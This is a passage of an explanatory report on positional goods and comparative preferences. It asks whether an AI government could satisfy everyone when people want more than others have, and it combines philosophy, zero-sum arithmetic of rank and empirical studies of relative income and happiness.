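# Whether an AI government could satisfy everyone when satisfaction depends on relative standing

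## What it means to want more than others have

Anna and Bram are neighbours whose houses are 120 square metres each, and each wants a larger house than the other's. Anna extends hers to 150, and Bram then extends his to 180. However long they continue and however much money they have, at most one of them can have the larger house at any moment, and neither does if the houses are equal. If each had wanted 150 square metres regardless of the size of the other's house, a builder could have satisfied both.

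Wishes like Anna and Bram's are a problem for anyone who governs. A government can help people get more housing, schooling and income, but it is much less clear that it can help all of them get more than their neighbours have. Economists and philosophers have worked on this problem for decades. It also came up in forum debates around 2010 about whether a very powerful artificial intelligence could give everyone what they value. One participant argued that the wish for superior status makes this impossible.

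### Standing, comparison and the people one compares with

*Standing* is a person's position relative to others on any scale people use to compare themselves, such as house size, salary or chess rating. *Rank* is standing expressed as a place in an order, such as first, second or last. Standing can change while rank stays the same. If Bram's house measures 120 square metres, Anna ranks first whether hers measures 121 or 300, but few people would say that Bram stands equally well in both cases.

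A *comparative preference* is a preference whose satisfaction depends on how one's own position compares with someone else's. If Anna's house measures *a* square metres and Bram's measures *b*, Anna's wish for at least 150 square metres is *a* ≥ 150, which does not depend on Bram's house. Her wish for the larger house is *a* > *b*, which Bram can defeat by enlarging his own. Karl Marx described this effect in 1849, in a passage that opens Drissen's study of competition for position, *A Losing Game*. He wrote that a small house meets every social demand on a dwelling as long as the houses around it are equally small. Once a palace is built beside it, the house "shrinks into a hut" and the occupant feels cramped, even though the house has not changed.

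A person's *reference group* is the people they compare themselves with. For Marx's householder, it is his neighbors. Plutarch has Julius Caesar remark, on passing a small village of barbarians, that he would rather be the first man there than the second in Rome. Caesar would have had the same abilities in either place but a different standing, because the people around him would have been different. A government can therefore learn rather little from a table of incomes about who feels left behind. A dentist in the top tenth of national earners may compare herself only with other dentists and rank near the bottom.

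### Hirsch's positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term *positional good* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He wanted to explain, among other things, why people kept wanting economic growth when its results kept disappointing them. Part of his answer was that the economy has two divisions. In the material economy, each hour of labour can produce more over time, so many more people can have tomorrow what only some can afford today. Routledge, the book's publisher, gives flushing toilets and high-quality food as examples. In the positional economy, things are scarce in ways that higher productivity does not relieve.

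Hirsch never precisely defined positional goods. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs a definition from his use of the term. It defines them as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. The qualifications matter because a town can build a second road to relieve a crowded one, and a suburb can usually take a few more houses before it stops being pleasant.

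The limits have different causes. The supply of Old Masters and natural coast is physically limited because nobody can make more. The limit on status symbols is social, because owners enjoy their scarcity and a manufacturer who doubles the output destroys part of what they paid for. In suburbs, the limit comes from crowding. Residents may have moved there to be near open country, with no thought of outdoing anyone, but they lose that benefit when another suburb goes up between them and the fields.

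As Tyssedal explains, all these goods are "positional" because access to them depends on a person's place in the distribution of something else, usually money. Their supply cannot grow to meet demand. If two homes are for sale in an attractive neighbourhood, they go to the two households that can or will pay the most, and if every household's income doubled, the same two would probably still get them. Sought-after jobs go to the applicants with the best qualifications. When more people qualify, employers can ask for more, so everybody studies longer for the same jobs. Hirsch's own image for this was "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." In his chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he held that people who want distinction, exclusive access or a top post will go on wanting them however much the economy grows. He also called the competition for such goods zero-sum,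 meaning that one person's gain is always matched by others' losses, but that claim needs to be tested separately.

Philosophers have since given the term another meaning. In a 2006 article, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how much of that good the owner has compared with others. Drissen illustrates the difference with a beach house. It is positional in Hirsch's sense because nobody can make more beachfront, and in Brighouse and Swift's sense to the extent that its owner gets less out of it once her peers have beach houses too. A master's degree is positional only in the second sense, because universities can award as many as they like, but each additional one makes the others worth less to holders competing for jobs.

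In this report, a positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. This definition is close to Brighouse and Swift's usage and fits Anna and Bram better than Hirsch's older concept does. Almost no good is entirely positional. Drissen notes that a house keeps out wind and rain whatever the neighbours build, so she prefers to speak of goods with positional value. Hirsch's concept is still useful for explaining why people may have to compete for rank even when they do not care about it. Someone who wants a quiet meadow only for its quiet must still outbid everyone else who wants it.

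### Five wishes that look alike

When Bram applies to extend his house yet again, the planning officer can tell from the form that he wants a bigger house, but not why. At least five different wishes could explain his application.

A person may want *to be above others*. The leading families of medieval San Gimignano, in Tuscany, built about eighty towers to display their power, not to live in. A tower shorter than all the others did this poorly. If two people each want to be above the other on the same scale at the same time, they cannot both get what they want, because *a* > *b* and *b* > *a* cannot both be true.

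A person may instead want only not to be below others. A boy who begs for the trainers that the rest of his class wears may be content to look like the others, without wanting to outdo anyone. If Anna and Bram both feel this way, equal houses satisfy them both. Only equal houses do, because if one house were better, the owner of the other would be unsatisfied. In a larger group where everybody minds being below anybody, any difference leaves someone unsatisfied. If even one member of such a group wants to be above the rest, it is impossible to satisfy everyone.

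The wish *to be treated as an equal* is more about how others behave toward you than how much they have. A tenant farmer may not mind that his landlord's house is ten times the size of his own, but mind a great deal that the landlord keeps him standing at the back door. It is mathematically possible for everyone to be treated as an equal at once, and governments have tried to provide some of this, for instance through equal votes.

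Someone else may want *to see a fair distribution*. A surgeon who thinks hospitals pay nurses too little wants a change that would narrow her own pay advantage. Her wish is about the whole distribution, and her own place in it may not matter to her, so it need not be a comparative preference in the sense defined above. A wish for fairness is also compatible with large inequalities, since a person who believes that the winner of a contest earned the prize can think a very unequal result is fair.

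Finally, people want *rank for what it brings*. A student may aim for the top ten in her year only because the medical school admits ten. Rank is then an *instrumental value* for her. For a classmate who would want to come first even if nothing followed from it, rank is a *terminal value*. In principle, one can tell the two apart by asking whether the person would still want the rank if everything else it brings were available without it. If the medical school opens two hundred places, the first student stops worrying about her rank, but her classmate does not. This remedy doesn't always work, because some of the things that rank brings are positional in Hirsch's sense, and their supply cannot be increased.

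Most people probably hold several of these wishes at once and could not say how strong each one is. They also have a motive to misreport them. "It is unfair" is a more acceptable argument at a planning hearing than "I want to beat him", and Bram may sincerely believe the first even though the second is his motive. A government that misjudges the mixture can waste a lot of effort. Equal houses, for example, would not help the tenant farmer at the back door, and they would disappoint two neighbours who each wanted to beat the other.

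### What "satisfy everyone" could mean

On the strictest reading, a government satisfies everyone only if it fully meets every preference that anyone has. No government can do this as long as Anna and Bram both keep wanting the larger house. But this failure has little to do with relative standing, because a standard this strict is also impossible to meet when two people each want the last seat on the same flight.

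On a more modest reading, satisfying everyone means getting each person above the level that he or she calls good enough. Bram can lose the contest over the houses and still be well above that level, because he likes his work and his children are healthy. How often this happens depends on how much people care about standing compared with other things, which researchers can try to measure. Even then, some people may call nothing short of first place good enough. And if Bram bases "good enough" on what the people around him have, a government that makes everyone richer also raises the level he needs to reach.

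On the remaining reading, a government succeeds when no one has a justified complaint left. Bram may always resent Anna's house, but he has no justified complaint against the council if it judged both applications by the same reasonable rules. This is probably the easiest standard for a government to meet and the easiest to abuse, because a government that alone decides which complaints are justified can meet it by declaring that none are.

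A government could satisfy everyone on one of the two weaker readings and still fail on the other. A servant who has learned to expect very little may call her life good enough even though she has good reason to complain about how her employer treats her. Bram is the reverse case, because he is miserable about a decision that wronged nobody.

### AI governments and friendly AI

An *AI government* here means a machine system that makes the final decisions on law and distribution. A program that sorts planning applications and recommends answers to a councillor is an adviser. If no official can overrule the program's answer, it is governing, at least in planning matters. The distinction can be unclear in practice, since a councillor who signs whatever the program recommends has left the decision to the program while still holding office.

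*Friendly AI* is an older name for a powerful AI that gives people what they value. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design study from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. That leaves open what a benevolent machine should do when people are mistaken about what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B.

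Yudkowsky proposed that an AI extend this from one man and two boxes to all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, and it would act where those wishes agree. This is called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would consider how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so the strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. Anna and Bram might lose interest in the contest once they had thought about it for long enough. If both kept the wish, their extrapolated volitions would conflict just as their present ones do, and the AI would have no agreement to act on in that matter.

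*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* describes the normative part of value alignment as deciding which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode in artificial agents. A preference for having more than others is difficult to encode, because satisfying it for one person can mean frustrating it for another.

A town council, a king and an AI would all fail to give both neighbours the larger house, because two houses cannot each be larger than the other. Greater intelligence would not change this. An AI might still find out more about what people want than a council can, or have means of satisfying them that a council lacks.

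This report first covers whether standing is zero-sum and how much of people's satisfaction depends on it, then whether comparative preferences should count and how a government could combine them. It next covers how a government might respond to these preferences, by promoting growth, taxing competition for standing, redesigning the rankings, or changing what people want and believe. Near the end, it covers what an AI could add, and then whether everyone could be satisfied.

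## Testing the claim that standing is zero-sum

### Two imaginary machines

The forum participant who thought that status makes friendly AI impossible imagined two machines, each meant to give people what they value. The first serves people who value a car or a house for its own properties. Finding out what they want and producing it is hard, but greater wealth makes it easier. The second serves people who value a thing by its rank among things of the same kind. They don't care how long their yacht is, only that it is the longest. If the machine gives everyone a Rolls-Royce, nobody's position changes. He argued that this second task is impossible because status is zero-sum, meaning that it is very hard to give one person more of it without taking the same amount from others.

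He took his examples from the memoirs of an actor and a film producer, and he linked one kind of wish with men and the other with women. His argument doesn't depend on the memoirs or on that link. He used the memoirs only to show that both kinds of wish exist, and he said himself that he had done no survey and that the difference between the sexes was not his subject. The argument works equally well for any group, of either sex, who want to stand above others for its own sake.

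However, his conclusion doesn't follow from his reason. Everyone can get what they want even when the total is fixed. For example, six people who want two litres of water each can all have them if there are twelve litres. The machine can also fail without a fixed total. Anna and Bram cannot both own the larger house, whether or not the winner's pleasure exactly equals the loser's disappointment. So we need to check both whether standing has a fixed total and how many people can get their wish at once.

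Other scholars besides Hirsch have said that the total is fixed. The economist Ugo Pagano, whom Drissen quotes, defined a positional good in a two-person economy as one where, if one person consumes some amount, the other must consume an equal negative amount. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) also described contests for position as zero-sum. But Drissen thinks the zero-sum label is hardly ever correct for goods that are positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense.

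### What has to add up

Suppose five people have different incomes and an official ranks them from 1 to 5. The ranks add up to 15, and they still do after any change in who earns what, because the official hands out the same five numbers again. If Anna climbs from fourth place to second, the two people she passes drop one place each. For *n* people, the ranks always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

When people tie, the total depends on how the tie is ranked. If two people tie for first place, an official can give each of them 1.5, the average of places 1 and 2, and the total stays the same. Sports tables usually give both of them a 1 and the next person a 3, which lowers the total in a group of three from 6 to 5. Under that rule, if all three people tie, they all rank first.

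A different score avoids the problem. Each person's score is the number of people who stand below them minus the number who stand above them. Each pair of people adds 1 to the higher person's score and subtracts 1 from the lower person's, or adds nothing to either if they are tied. The scores in a group therefore always add up to zero, however large the group is and however many ties it has.

Ranks leave out how far apart people are. Incomes of 20, 30 and 70 thousand euros have a mean of 40 thousand, and the differences from the mean are −20, −10 and +30 thousand, which again add up to zero. Such differences always do, because the mean multiplied by the number of people equals total income. If all three incomes double, the differences become −40, −20 and +60 thousand. They still add up to zero, but the poorest person is now twice as far below the mean.

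Whether the distance between people matters depends on what they are competing for. The philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar, whose distinction Drissen takes up, calls some positional goods ordinal, because only rank affects what a person gets. An applicant who comes second for a post loses it whether the winner was slightly better or much better. With cardinal positional goods, the size of the gap matters too. For example, what a family can rent depends on how much more the other families in town can pay.

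The proofs above show that standing is zero-sum when it is measured by rank or distance from the mean, but the claim is false for some other measures. For example, a person may compare herself with the richest person she knows. Dividing each of the three incomes by the highest gives about 0.29, 0.43 and 1, which add up to 1.71. If the incomes were equal, the total would be 3. Respect may also have no fixed total. A village where people greet each other as equals plausibly has more respect in it than one where everybody bows to a landlord who acknowledges nobody.

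### How many people can get their wish

The number of people a government can please depends on exactly what they wish for, so the government cannot work it out from these totals. For each wish, the table gives the largest number out of *n* people on one scale who can have it at the same time.

| The wish | Most people who can have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| To be above everyone else | 1 | Two people cannot each be above the other |
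| To be above the median | half of *n* | The median is the middle value, so at most half can be above it |
| To be above the mean | *n* − 1 | If all were above the mean, the mean would be higher |
| Not to be last, in the sense of having someone below | *n* − 1 | The person at the bottom has nobody below |
| To be below no one | *n* | All can have it if all are equal |

Nearly everyone in a group can be above average if "average" means the mean. If nine people earn 41 thousand euros and the tenth earns 31 thousand, the mean is 40 thousand and nine of the ten are above it. Similarly, a minister cannot get every school above average, but he could get all except one above the mean by letting that one become very bad. He could never get more than half of them above the median.

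The wish not to be last can also be read as a wish not to be alone at the bottom. On that reading, two people who tie for last place both get their wish, and so does everyone above them.

The forum argument was about people who want others to consider them better than "other people", which could mean everyone else, most others, or at least some others. An AI government can please one person on the first reading, up to half on the second, and all but one on the third. If everybody has this wish, the government can't satisfy them all on any reading, but failing one citizen in a million is very different from failing all but one.

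People often want to beat one particular person. A son wants to earn more than his father, or a clerk wants a better office than the clerk across the corridor. They can all succeed as long as the comparisons don't run in a circle. Suppose Anna wants to earn more than Bram, Bram wants to earn more than Carla, and Carla doesn't care what the others earn. Incomes of 50, 40 and 30 thousand euros give everyone what they want. If Carla starts wanting to earn more than Anna, at most two of the three can get their wish.

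On a single scale, circles like this are the only obstacle to granting all wishes of the form "I want to be above that person". If there is no circle, there is always somebody whom nobody else wants to be above. An official can rank that person first, find the next such person among those remaining, and continue until everyone is ranked.

All these numbers hold for a single moment. Over a year, a club with twelve members can make each of them president for a month. The forum participant suggested a more extreme form of turn-taking, in which people would travel near the speed of light, on trips timed to make their periods of high status seem longer to them than their periods of low status. He also suggested drugs with a similar effect. The ranks at any moment would still add up to the same total, but people would experience more time at high rank.

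### Why satisfaction can change when the ranks do not

A government presumably cares about rank because people do, and some care more than others. Suppose being first rather than second is worth 10 units of satisfaction to Anna and 2 to Bram. If Bram starts first and they swap places, Anna gains 10 and Bram loses 2. Total satisfaction rises by 8, even though there is still one first place and one second place.

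The same reasoning works for larger groups. Each person's change in satisfaction is the number of places they climb, counting a fall as negative, multiplied by what a place is worth to them. The places climbed always sum to zero, so if a place is worth the same to everybody, the total change in satisfaction is also zero. If it is worth more to some people than to others, the total is highest when those who care most stand highest.

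Drissen illustrates this point with two candidates to lead a political party. Ana has dreamed of leading it all her life, and Ben wants the post less. Their gain and loss would cancel only if they wanted it equally. Drissen finds the same imbalance in goods whose benefits do not depend on anyone's attitude. When wealthy households compete for larger houses, they gain a little prestige but push up prices until poorer families have to leave the neighbourhood. She therefore proposes calling such competitions *win-lose*. One side can gain only if another loses, but a gain of 5 can come with a loss of 1 or 10.

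Drissen also considers the reply that the total amount of status may be fixed, and that the differences come only from the jobs and houses attached to it. She grants that this may be true in the abstract, but answers that nobody can have pure status, because it always comes with a house, a job or something else that people can see. This is a good answer for describing real competitions. It is weaker against the forum argument, which is about people who want the status itself and would keep wanting it if they had everything else. But even if the total is fixed, the same share of status can still be worth 10 to Anna and 2 to Bram.

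Satisfaction may have no agreed unit, in which case nobody can compare Anna's 10 with Bram's 2. But the zero-sum claim also depends on such comparisons, because nobody can say that gains and losses cancel out without comparing them between people.

People who care unequally about standing also have a reason to trade. Anna could pay Bram for first place, and any payment worth between 2 and 10 units would leave both better off. *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure* shows how this could happen among workers who care about relative income and can choose their co-workers. Suppose Carla's work is worth 60 thousand euros a year to a firm and her colleague Dirk's is worth 40 thousand. Carla would give up 8 thousand to have a colleague who earns less than she does, and Dirk would give up only 1 thousand to avoid being the lower-paid one. If the firm pays Carla 55 thousand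 and Dirk 45 thousand, both are better off than if they worked apart for 60 thousand and 40 thousand. Carla gives up 5 thousand for a position worth 8 thousand to her, and the extra 5 thousand Dirk receives more than makes up for being the lower-paid one.

Drissen claims that positional competition leaves no room for changes that help some people and hurt nobody. This is true of rank alone, but not when people can exchange rank for money or anything else they value. In such a market, however, a rich person can outbid a poor person who wants the same place more, so the highest places may go to people with the most money and only a mild interest in rank.

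Even people with identical tastes can get different amounts of satisfaction from the same rank. *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* (Becker, Murphy and Werning, 2003) assumes that high status makes additional consumption more enjoyable, and models status positions as things that people buy and sell. Suppose, for example, that satisfaction equals status multiplied by consumption. Two people consume 10 and 20 units, and there are two positions, with status 1 and 2. Total satisfaction is 10 + 40 = 50 if the person who consumes 20 units has the higher position, but 20 + 20 = 40 if the other person has it.

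Total satisfaction is fixed when people have the same tastes and only rank matters. If five people all value first place at 20, the next three places at 8, 6 and 4, and last place at 0, their satisfaction adds up to 38 however an official arranges them. The total can change, even with identical tastes, when satisfaction depends on how far each person's income is from the mean. Suppose each thousand euros above the mean adds one point of satisfaction and each thousand below it subtracts two. Incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 70,000 euros then produce satisfaction of −40, −20 and +30, or −30 in total. Three equal incomes of 40,000 euros produce a total of zero, so the government can raise the total by narrowing the gaps.

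People may also judge themselves on different scales. As *Parallel Status Hierarchies* points out, most drivers can be above average by their own standards if some value speed, others safety and others consideration.

Finally, the competition itself uses up resources. If Anna and Bram both extend their houses from 120 to 180 square metres, their relative standing is unchanged and both have paid a builder. Both would have been better off if they had agreed not to extend. In a strictly zero-sum contest between two people, no agreement can benefit both, because whatever helps one hurts the other by the same amount. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* finds the same waste in a model where people care about their rank in the consumption of one good. When each person makes the best choice given what the others do, everyone spends too much on that good.

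### A model of income and comparison

Most people want income for what it buys as well as for how it compares. A simple formula covers both:

*u* = *x* − *a* · *m*

Here *u* is a person's satisfaction, *x* is their own income and *m* is the group's mean income. The letter *a*, which earlier stood for the size of Anna's house, is now the weight of comparison, a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0, people do not care what others earn. If *a* is 1, they care only about how far their own income is above or below the mean.

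Total satisfaction for *n* people is the sum of their incomes minus *a* · *m* for each person. The incomes add up to *n* · *m*, so the total is *n* · *m* − *a* · *n* · *m* = (1 − *a*) · *n* · *m*, which is total income multiplied by (1 − *a*). The numbers for incomes of 20, 30 and 70 thousand euros are as follows.

| Weight of comparison | Income 20 | Income 30 | Income 70 | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
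| *a* = 0 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 120 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| *a* = 1 | −20 | −10 | 30 | 0 |

If the weight *a* is exactly 1, the total is always zero, whatever people earn. At any lower weight, new income raises the total.

New income for one person still hurts the others. If *a* is 0.5 and the poorest of the three earns 30 thousand more, her income rises to 50 thousand and the mean rises from 40 to 50 thousand. Her satisfaction rises from 0 to 25, while the other two each lose 5 even though their incomes haven't changed. Total satisfaction rises by 15, so the change is win-lose but not zero-sum. If all three had instead received 10 thousand more, each would have gained 5, although equal raises would help nobody if *a* were 1.

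If the government instead moves existing income, taking 10 thousand euros from the richest person and giving it to the poorest, total income and total satisfaction both stay the same. This holds for any value of *a*, including 0, where nobody compares themselves with anyone, so the result must come from the assumption that a euro is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor.

That assumption is a serious weakness, because a euro usually matters more to a poor person. It also means the formula cannot represent Anna and Bram's swap, since the total does not change when two people exchange incomes, even if one of them cares much more about comparison. And the formula assumes that everyone compares themselves with the mean, when a real person may look only at colleagues or a brother-in-law.

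Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, had people choose between hypothetical societies and found a strong average concern for relative income. When they put their results into a formula in which additional income matters less to people who already have a lot, they found that a rise in someone's income could even leave society as a whole worse off. This might happen because a very rich person hardly notices another thousand euros, but the thousand raises the mean that many poorer people compare themselves with.

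### An argument from unequal "measure"

The calculations so far count each person once, which may be wrong according to a forum argument from 2026. Some theories in physics and philosophy give observers different amounts of *measure*, which is roughly how much an observer's experience counts in the universe as a whole. If people live in computer simulations, for instance, some might run on more hardware than others.

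Suppose one person has measure 2 and another has measure 1, and they compete for a position. The winner gains 10 units of satisfaction and the loser loses 10, so the unweighted total is zero whoever wins. If each person's satisfaction is weighted by their measure, the total is 20 − 10 = +10 when the person with more measure wins and 10 − 20 = −10 when the other does. The contest is therefore not zero-sum under this weighting, and someone who suspects that she has a lot of measure might feel freer to pursue status.

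The replies were sceptical. One gave the example of Alice, who knows that either she or Bob has 95 per cent of their combined measure. She decides that she is probably the one, because she is Alice, and steals Bob's pie. Bob could reason the same way about her pie.

Another reply was that two people in conversation are part of a single computation, and it would be odd for one part to be more real than another. If someone simulated a famous man a thousand times, the people he talks to would also be simulated a thousand times. A third participant doubted that there is any universal scale for adding up satisfaction, and thought a better argument was that people see status differently, so one person's gain can feel larger than the other's loss.

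The argument's arithmetic is correct, and it is the same as in Anna and Bram's swap, with measure in place of how much each of them cares. But a government can at least ask Anna and Bram how much they care, or observe what they will pay, whereas it has no way to find out anyone's measure. Officials who believed they could find it out would have an excuse to favour whomever they liked.

### Moving people up and down

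Suppose a civil service has a hundred grades with one official in each, and a new government wants to raise the standing of officials from poor families. It can do this only by lowering others. If grade 1 is the top and the government moves one official from grade 80 to grade 30, fifty colleagues drop one grade each. Adding grades at the top would not avoid this, because the order of the officials would stay the same. A promise to raise everyone's rank on this scale is false, whoever makes it and however much money is available.

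The government can still choose who stands where, and that choice can affect how satisfied people are overall. It can also shrink the differences in pay and authority between the grades, so that being fiftieth is less of a disadvantage. If the officials want only to avoid being below anyone, it can abolish the grades. Even with these measures, one official can stand above another only if the other stands below.

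How good or bad it is to change people's standing depends on the size of the gains and losses, and on who gains and who loses. Drissen applies this to three theories of justice, using a competition that the better-off win. If every such competition were strictly zero-sum, a utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, would have to be indifferent to all of them, since a gain of 5 would always come with a loss of 5. If the gains and losses can differ, a utilitarian should welcome a competition where a gain of 5 comes with a loss of 1 and oppose one where the loss is 10.

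A prioritarian gives more weight to the well-being of people who are worse off. If their losses count double, a gain of 5 for the better-off and a loss of 5 for the worse-off give a total of 5 − 10 = −5. Any extra weight for the worse-off makes the total negative when the gain and loss are equal, so a prioritarian who believes the zero-sum claim must object to every competition of this kind. If the loss is only 1, the total is 5 − 2 = +3 and the prioritarian no longer has this objection. The third theory, leximin, gives absolute priority to the worst-off, so its supporters object to any loss for them, however small, whether or not the gains and losses are equal.

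Except under leximin, a government that wants to redistribute standing has to know how much people care about it. Asking them is risky because every official has a reason to exaggerate if the higher grades go to those who say they care most.

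## Measuring how much people's satisfaction depends on standing

Researchers have mostly measured how much people care about standing in settings where nobody gains by exaggerating it. They have asked people to choose between imaginary societies, compared people's reported happiness with their neighbours' earnings, and observed how people react when they learn their colleagues' pay.

### Choices between imaginary societies

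Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two societies with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and other people would earn $200,000. About half preferred the first society, where they would earn half as much but more than everyone else.

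The answers depended on what people were choosing. According to the blog post *Mea Culpa*, which collects such results, people cared most about their relative position in traits such as physical attractiveness and intelligence, and least in vacation time. In 2005 the same two researchers reported that health and safety were also among the areas where relative position mattered least. A government can therefore probably give everyone longer holidays or safer streets without causing much competition to have more than others. Grolleau and Saïd repeated the survey in France and got mostly consistent results (*Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, 2008).

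It is less clear who cares most about standing. The 2005 survey showed no significant influence of age, gender or income, but *Mea Culpa* also quotes a study in which women cared more about relative income than men did.

These choices are easy to study but hard to interpret. Nobody who picks the first society has to live on $50,000. Some respondents may also have doubted that prices would really be the same. If everyone else earns $200,000, a person with $100,000 will probably be outbid for any house near the sea, so someone with no interest in rank could still have a reason to choose the first society. The question also can't separate two of the wishes that matter most to a government, the wish to be above others and the wish only not to be below them. A person with either wish would choose the first society, because they would be above the others there and below them in the second.

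### Richer neighbours and higher ranks

Happiness surveys use people's real circumstances instead of imaginary societies. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2004) uses an American survey that interviewed about 10,000 people in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. Participants rated their happiness from 1 to 7. The main analysis covers people who were married or living with a partner at both interviews, and compares their ratings with average earnings in their home area, which typically had about 150,000 inhabitants. People in higher-earning areas were less happy than people with similar incomes and other characteristics in lower-earning areas.

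Comparing people's happiness with actual local earnings could mislead, because a badly run city might lose both jobs and happy residents. Luttmer therefore predicted each area's earnings from the jobs its residents held and what those jobs paid in other states. If nurses' pay rises nationally, predicted earnings rise most in areas with many nurses, regardless of how well those areas are run.

People in rich areas might also use the word "happy" differently. Someone with cheerful, prosperous neighbours may answer 5 where she would once have answered 6, although she feels no worse. To check this, Luttmer looked at questions with more concrete answers. People with richer neighbours worried more often about paying their bills and argued more often with their partners about money. However, they did not score significantly higher on an index of depression, so the check was only partly reassuring.

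The effect was more than twice as large for people who socialised with a neighbour at least once a month as for those who did so less often. How often people saw friends who lived elsewhere made no significant difference. This fits the idea that people compare themselves with the neighbours they know.

The result is weaker because it rests mainly on comparing different people. When Luttmer followed the same people from one interview to the next, the estimate was similar in size but much less certain. Among people who stayed in the same area, the estimate was too imprecise to be informative.

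Luttmer used average earnings, but people may care more about their place in the order. Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, tested this with 86,679 answers from a British household survey between 1997 and 2004. They measured each person's rank as

*R* = (*i* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of people in the group and *i* is the person's place counted from the bottom. This is the share of the others who have a lower income, so it is 0 for the person at the bottom, 1 for the person at the top and 0.5 for the person in the middle.

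After adjustment for age, education, employment and other differences, the highest earners were about 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives than the lowest. A standard deviation measures how widely the answers typically spread around their average. When the same analysis included both income and rank, rank still predicted satisfaction, but income added nothing to the prediction.

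This evidence is weaker than it looks. Within the whole sample in a given year, each income has exactly one rank, so rank is just income measured on a scale with different spacing. Rank might predict satisfaction better only because additional money matters less to the rich, and this scale happens to capture that well. A better test is to rank people within smaller groups, because £30,000 may rank high among people in their early twenties and low among people in their forties. Boyce and colleagues did this by region, by age, and by sex and education together, and rank still predicted satisfaction better than either income or the group's average income.

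The margin was small, though. In the whole sample, the analysis with rank explained 8.38 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction, and the one with income 8.26 per cent. When the researchers looked only at changes within the same person's life, the estimated effect of rank fell from 0.30 to 0.06. Perhaps cheerful people both earn more and report more satisfaction, which would inflate the 0.30. Errors in reported income may also have shrunk the 0.06. Boyce and colleagues also acknowledged that a high rank may change how people rate their happiness without changing how happy they are, a problem like the one Luttmer had tried to rule out.

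### When people learn what others earn

Researchers can choose at random who learns about their colleagues' pay, though they can't give people richer neighbours at random. In March 2008, the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, published a searchable database of state employees' salaries. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) e-mailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about the database. Within ten days, they asked all employees at those campuses about their pay and jobs.

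The e-mail increased use of the website. Almost half of the employees who received it had used the site, compared with about 19 per cent of those who had not received it. At one campus, the researchers also asked what people had looked up. Of the new users prompted by the e-mail, 87 per cent had looked at the pay of colleagues in their own department.

Card and colleagues then compared people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job with those who earned more. Among the lower earners, the e-mail reduced satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter. The higher earners showed no significant change. People's pay rank predicted their reaction better than the gap in dollars did.

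The effect on people who looked at the salaries was probably larger. The e-mail led only about 28% of recipients to use the site. If it affected nobody else, the effect on that 28% was about 3.6 times the average effect across all recipients, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. A government shouldn't apply that figure to everyone, because people who look up their colleagues' salaries probably care more about what their colleagues earn than people who ignore the e-mail.

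Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and those who had received the e-mail were slightly less likely to answer. The phrase "pay inequality" in the e-mail might also have been enough to annoy low earners. Card and colleagues tested whether either problem explained the result by sending other employees a similar e-mail about a website that listed only top administrators' pay. That e-mail reduced the response rate by about as much, but did not make low earners significantly less satisfied.

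It is less certain that the information changed what people did. Two to three years later, the lowest-paid quarter of those who had received the e-mail were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, but the difference could be due to chance. California was in a severe recession at the time, and some people who wanted to leave may not have found another job.

A much larger disclosure happened in Norway, where tax records became easily accessible online in 2001. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to study the effect on well-being. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction grew by 21 per cent.

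This evidence covers a whole country and many years, but it does not come from a randomized experiment. Simply comparing the years before and after 2001 could also pick up other changes in Norwegian life. Perez-Truglia therefore used several methods, including *triple differences*, which subtracts the change in a group that the policy should have affected less. A wider happiness gap between rich and poor could also mean that the rich became happier, the poor became unhappier, or both.

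Norwegians could look up one another's incomes, so a man who already knew he was poor might have suffered because his neighbours now knew it too. There was some evidence that people had changed their beliefs about where they stood, but Perez-Truglia thought this probably did not explain the whole effect.

Both studies suggest that a government can change how satisfied people are with their standing without changing anyone's income. Employers can do the same. About a third of American companies had contracts that forbade employees to discuss their pay, and Card and colleagues concluded that employers have a reason to keep pay secret, since disclosure upsets low earners more than it pleases high earners. But secrecy also keeps underpaid workers from finding out that they are underpaid. Norway later tried something between secrecy and full disclosure. From 2014, according to the American Economic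 Association, people could find out who had searched for their tax records, which might discourage snooping on friends.

Some studies have found no harm from other people's good fortune. Card and colleagues cite Kuhn and colleagues, who studied a Dutch lottery and found that people did not become less happy when their neighbours won. They also cite laboratory experiments in which workers' effort depended strongly on their own wages but not on their co-workers'.

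### Putting a number on the comparison

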